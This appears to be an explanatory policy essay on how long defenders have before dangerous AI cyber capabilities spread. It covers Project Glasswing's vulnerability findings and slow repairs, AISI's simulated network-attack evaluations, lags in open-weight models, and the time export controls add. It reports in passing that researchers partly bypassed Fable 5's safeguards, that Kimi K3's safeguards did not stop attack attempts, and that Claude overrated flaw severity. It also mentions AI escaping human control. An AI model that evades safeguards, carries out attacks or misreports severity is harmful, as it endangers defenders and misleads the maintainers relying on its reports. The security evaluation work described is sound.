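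In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can prepare defences. Toner accepts that a capability will spread, because the cost of matching it keeps falling. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release. Better forecasts also help, because people can start preparing before the model exists. OpenAI, for example, warned about GPT-6 Astra in August, about four weeks before it began releasing the model.

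### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to 100 million dollars in credits for using the model. Participants search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements.

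When OpenAI released Astra in September, it restricted only the advanced cyber functions. Ordinary customers can use the model for other work, but safeguards must stop them from using the restricted functions. Mythos Preview's limited release relied less on safeguards because most people had no access to the model.

Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's approach. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, said that nobody had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with the safeguards that Amazon researchers partly bypassed. The company had restricted models of this strength to chosen defenders for about two months.

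### Many flaws, few repairs

By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check most of them yet, because researchers by convention keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

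Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, 1,094 of them serious. Repairs have been much slower:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Repairs in Anthropic's public records |
|---|---|---|
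| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The May repair count comes from Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) took the September number from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws. Poireault (2026) reports Garrity's November count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

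These counts are probably too low. In September the dashboard showed 421 repairs, twice the ledger's count, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But even 421 repairs would be under 2 per cent of the findings by then.

The delay comes mostly from human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, report it and write a patch. By 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. If that took the six months since the launch, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years at the same pace. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

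Anthropic now also lets maintainers request a scan and sort the findings themselves, which moves work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described low-severity flaws. Other security researchers have searched curl's code unusually thoroughly, so any new tool would find it hard to detect more flaws there. But the ledger suggests that Claude overrates severity in other projects too. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

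Companies can patch their own code faster. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to coordinate with volunteers. A head start therefore helps large companies with security staff more than small open-source projects, even when many companies depend on those projects.

The advantage over attackers may also have been smaller than the number of findings suggests. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it (writing code that uses it in an attack) as separate skills. On benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier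 trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because spending on the search rose at the same time and earlier models were already good at finding them.

If Epoch AI is right, the limited release mainly kept a better tool for writing exploits away from attackers. Both defenders and attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on the market.

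### How far open-weight models lag behind

Defenders' extra time to prepare for cyberattacks ends when attackers can download a comparable model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures the lag before this happens by giving models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, and by running longer simulated attacks. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation, a model has to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

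AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on such simulations in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. One company's restraint therefore left only a short period before a competitor had a similar model, although Epoch AI found the released version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

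AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of the leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months:

| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | Success on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 | Progress through simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

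The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data for a lag of four to eight months, but that figure compares models' general abilities, not their cyber abilities.

A buffer of four to seven months from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April would end between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they follow the older trend instead, the buffer would last until between March and June 2027, because Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of that trend.

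How much time restricted release gives defenders depends on the ability, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later did. But K3 reached only step 17 of the attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 also failed to produce an exploit that could run an attacker's own code for any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading models produced such exploits for 20 of the flaws on average.

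Anyone with K3's weights could therefore use it to attack small, poorly defended networks, given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. K3's safeguards would not have done much to stop an attacker either, since they did not prevent the model from attempting attacks during the tests.

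Running such a model can also be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at one of AISI's simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

### How much time chip limits add

Better algorithms help followers catch up, but chip limits can slow them. Toner thinks export controls cannot stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but could reduce the number of developers with clusters large enough to train a frontier model. If fewer developers can match the leaders, it may take longer before one of them publishes a comparable model. Once that model is published, chip limits help much less, because running it takes little hardware.

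The formula for the delay caused by export controls also gives a rough length for the buffer. Let $Q$ be the factor by which the leader's effective compute exceeds that of the best open-weight developer, and let $G$ again be the yearly growth in the follower's effective compute. The follower catches up with the leader's present level after

$$\text{months of buffer} = 12 \times \frac{\log Q}{\log G}$$

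With fourfold yearly growth in hardware and threefold progress in algorithms, $G$ is 12, and a lag of four to seven months implies that $Q$ is between 2.3 and 4.3. Halving the follower's chips doubles $Q$:

| Algorithmic progress | Buffer at the present gap | Buffer if the follower loses half its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year ($G = 12$) | 4–7 months | 7.3–10.3 months |
| Tenfold a year ($G = 40$) | 2.7–4.7 months | 4.9–7.0 months |

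Faster catch-up progress can cancel most of the gain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, halving the follower's chips leaves defenders with barely more than the original four to seven months. As with export controls, distillation could shorten these times and a shortage of chips for experiments could lengthen them. The measured lag already reflects existing export controls, and it shrank between 2025 and 2026 while they were in force.

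### Software flaws and biological threats

Developers can repair a software flaw and send the same patch to every user. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so four to seven months is enough time for many repairs if someone is available to make them. A patch does not protect a machine until someone installs it. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* describes a severe flaw that OpenAI and other researchers discovered in PHP, an open-source programming language. The flaw had existed since 2014, and American agencies including the NSA and FBI told users to update their systems or take them offline.

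Protection against a new pathogen can't be sent out like a software patch, because researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health services have to deliver it. Toner suggests investing in drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a biosecurity expert. Screening and stockpiles could be ready sooner than new vaccines, but they also need suppliers, money and rules.

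The time available to prepare for biological attacks is also less certain than for cyberattacks. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities, so its estimate of four to seven months does not apply to biology. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests gave clear warning of that ability. If she is right, governments should start on the slowest defences before there is proof that a model has helped someone build a weapon.

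### Adaptation or prevention

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For an attack on a power grid, this could mean making attackers easier to catch, using AI to strengthen the grid's defences, and keeping spare equipment to restore power. The paper recommends such measures alongside limits on AI models, partly because the limits also block useful work. For instance, a model that knows less virology might be less useful to medical researchers as well as to terrorists.

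The main objection is that some attacks may be too cheap or too hard to stop, so Scher and colleagues favour a treaty over relying on better defences. Defenders may have to protect thousands of hospitals and power stations, while an attacker needs only one weak target. A single successful attack with a pathogen could kill millions of people. Toner agrees that one attack could be catastrophic and that society is not ready to prevent it reliably.

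She replies that permanent prevention would also fail. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors eventually have to watch anyone who owns enough land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also stresses that nuclear controls were very costly and were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for the first developer of a capability, but they constrain later developers less each year.

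This is a strong argument against trying to keep a fixed capability scarce for ever. It doesn't show that defenders will be ready in time, and Toner admits they might not be, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues.

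The two sides disagree less about misuse than their slogans would imply. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation would be satisfied with delaying open releases by a year or two, and she supports some delay herself. This delay would be hard to achieve with chip limits alone. In the calculation above, adding a year to the buffer requires cutting the follower's compute to a twelfth if algorithms improve threefold annually, or to a fortieth if they improve tenfold. Developers could add the same year by keeping their weights private, but every developer with a comparable model, including those in China, would have to do so.

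Holding back new models also doesn't restrict the ones people have already downloaded. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make those models much better at hacking. Attackers could use the technique as soon as they learned of it, and defenders might have no buffer.
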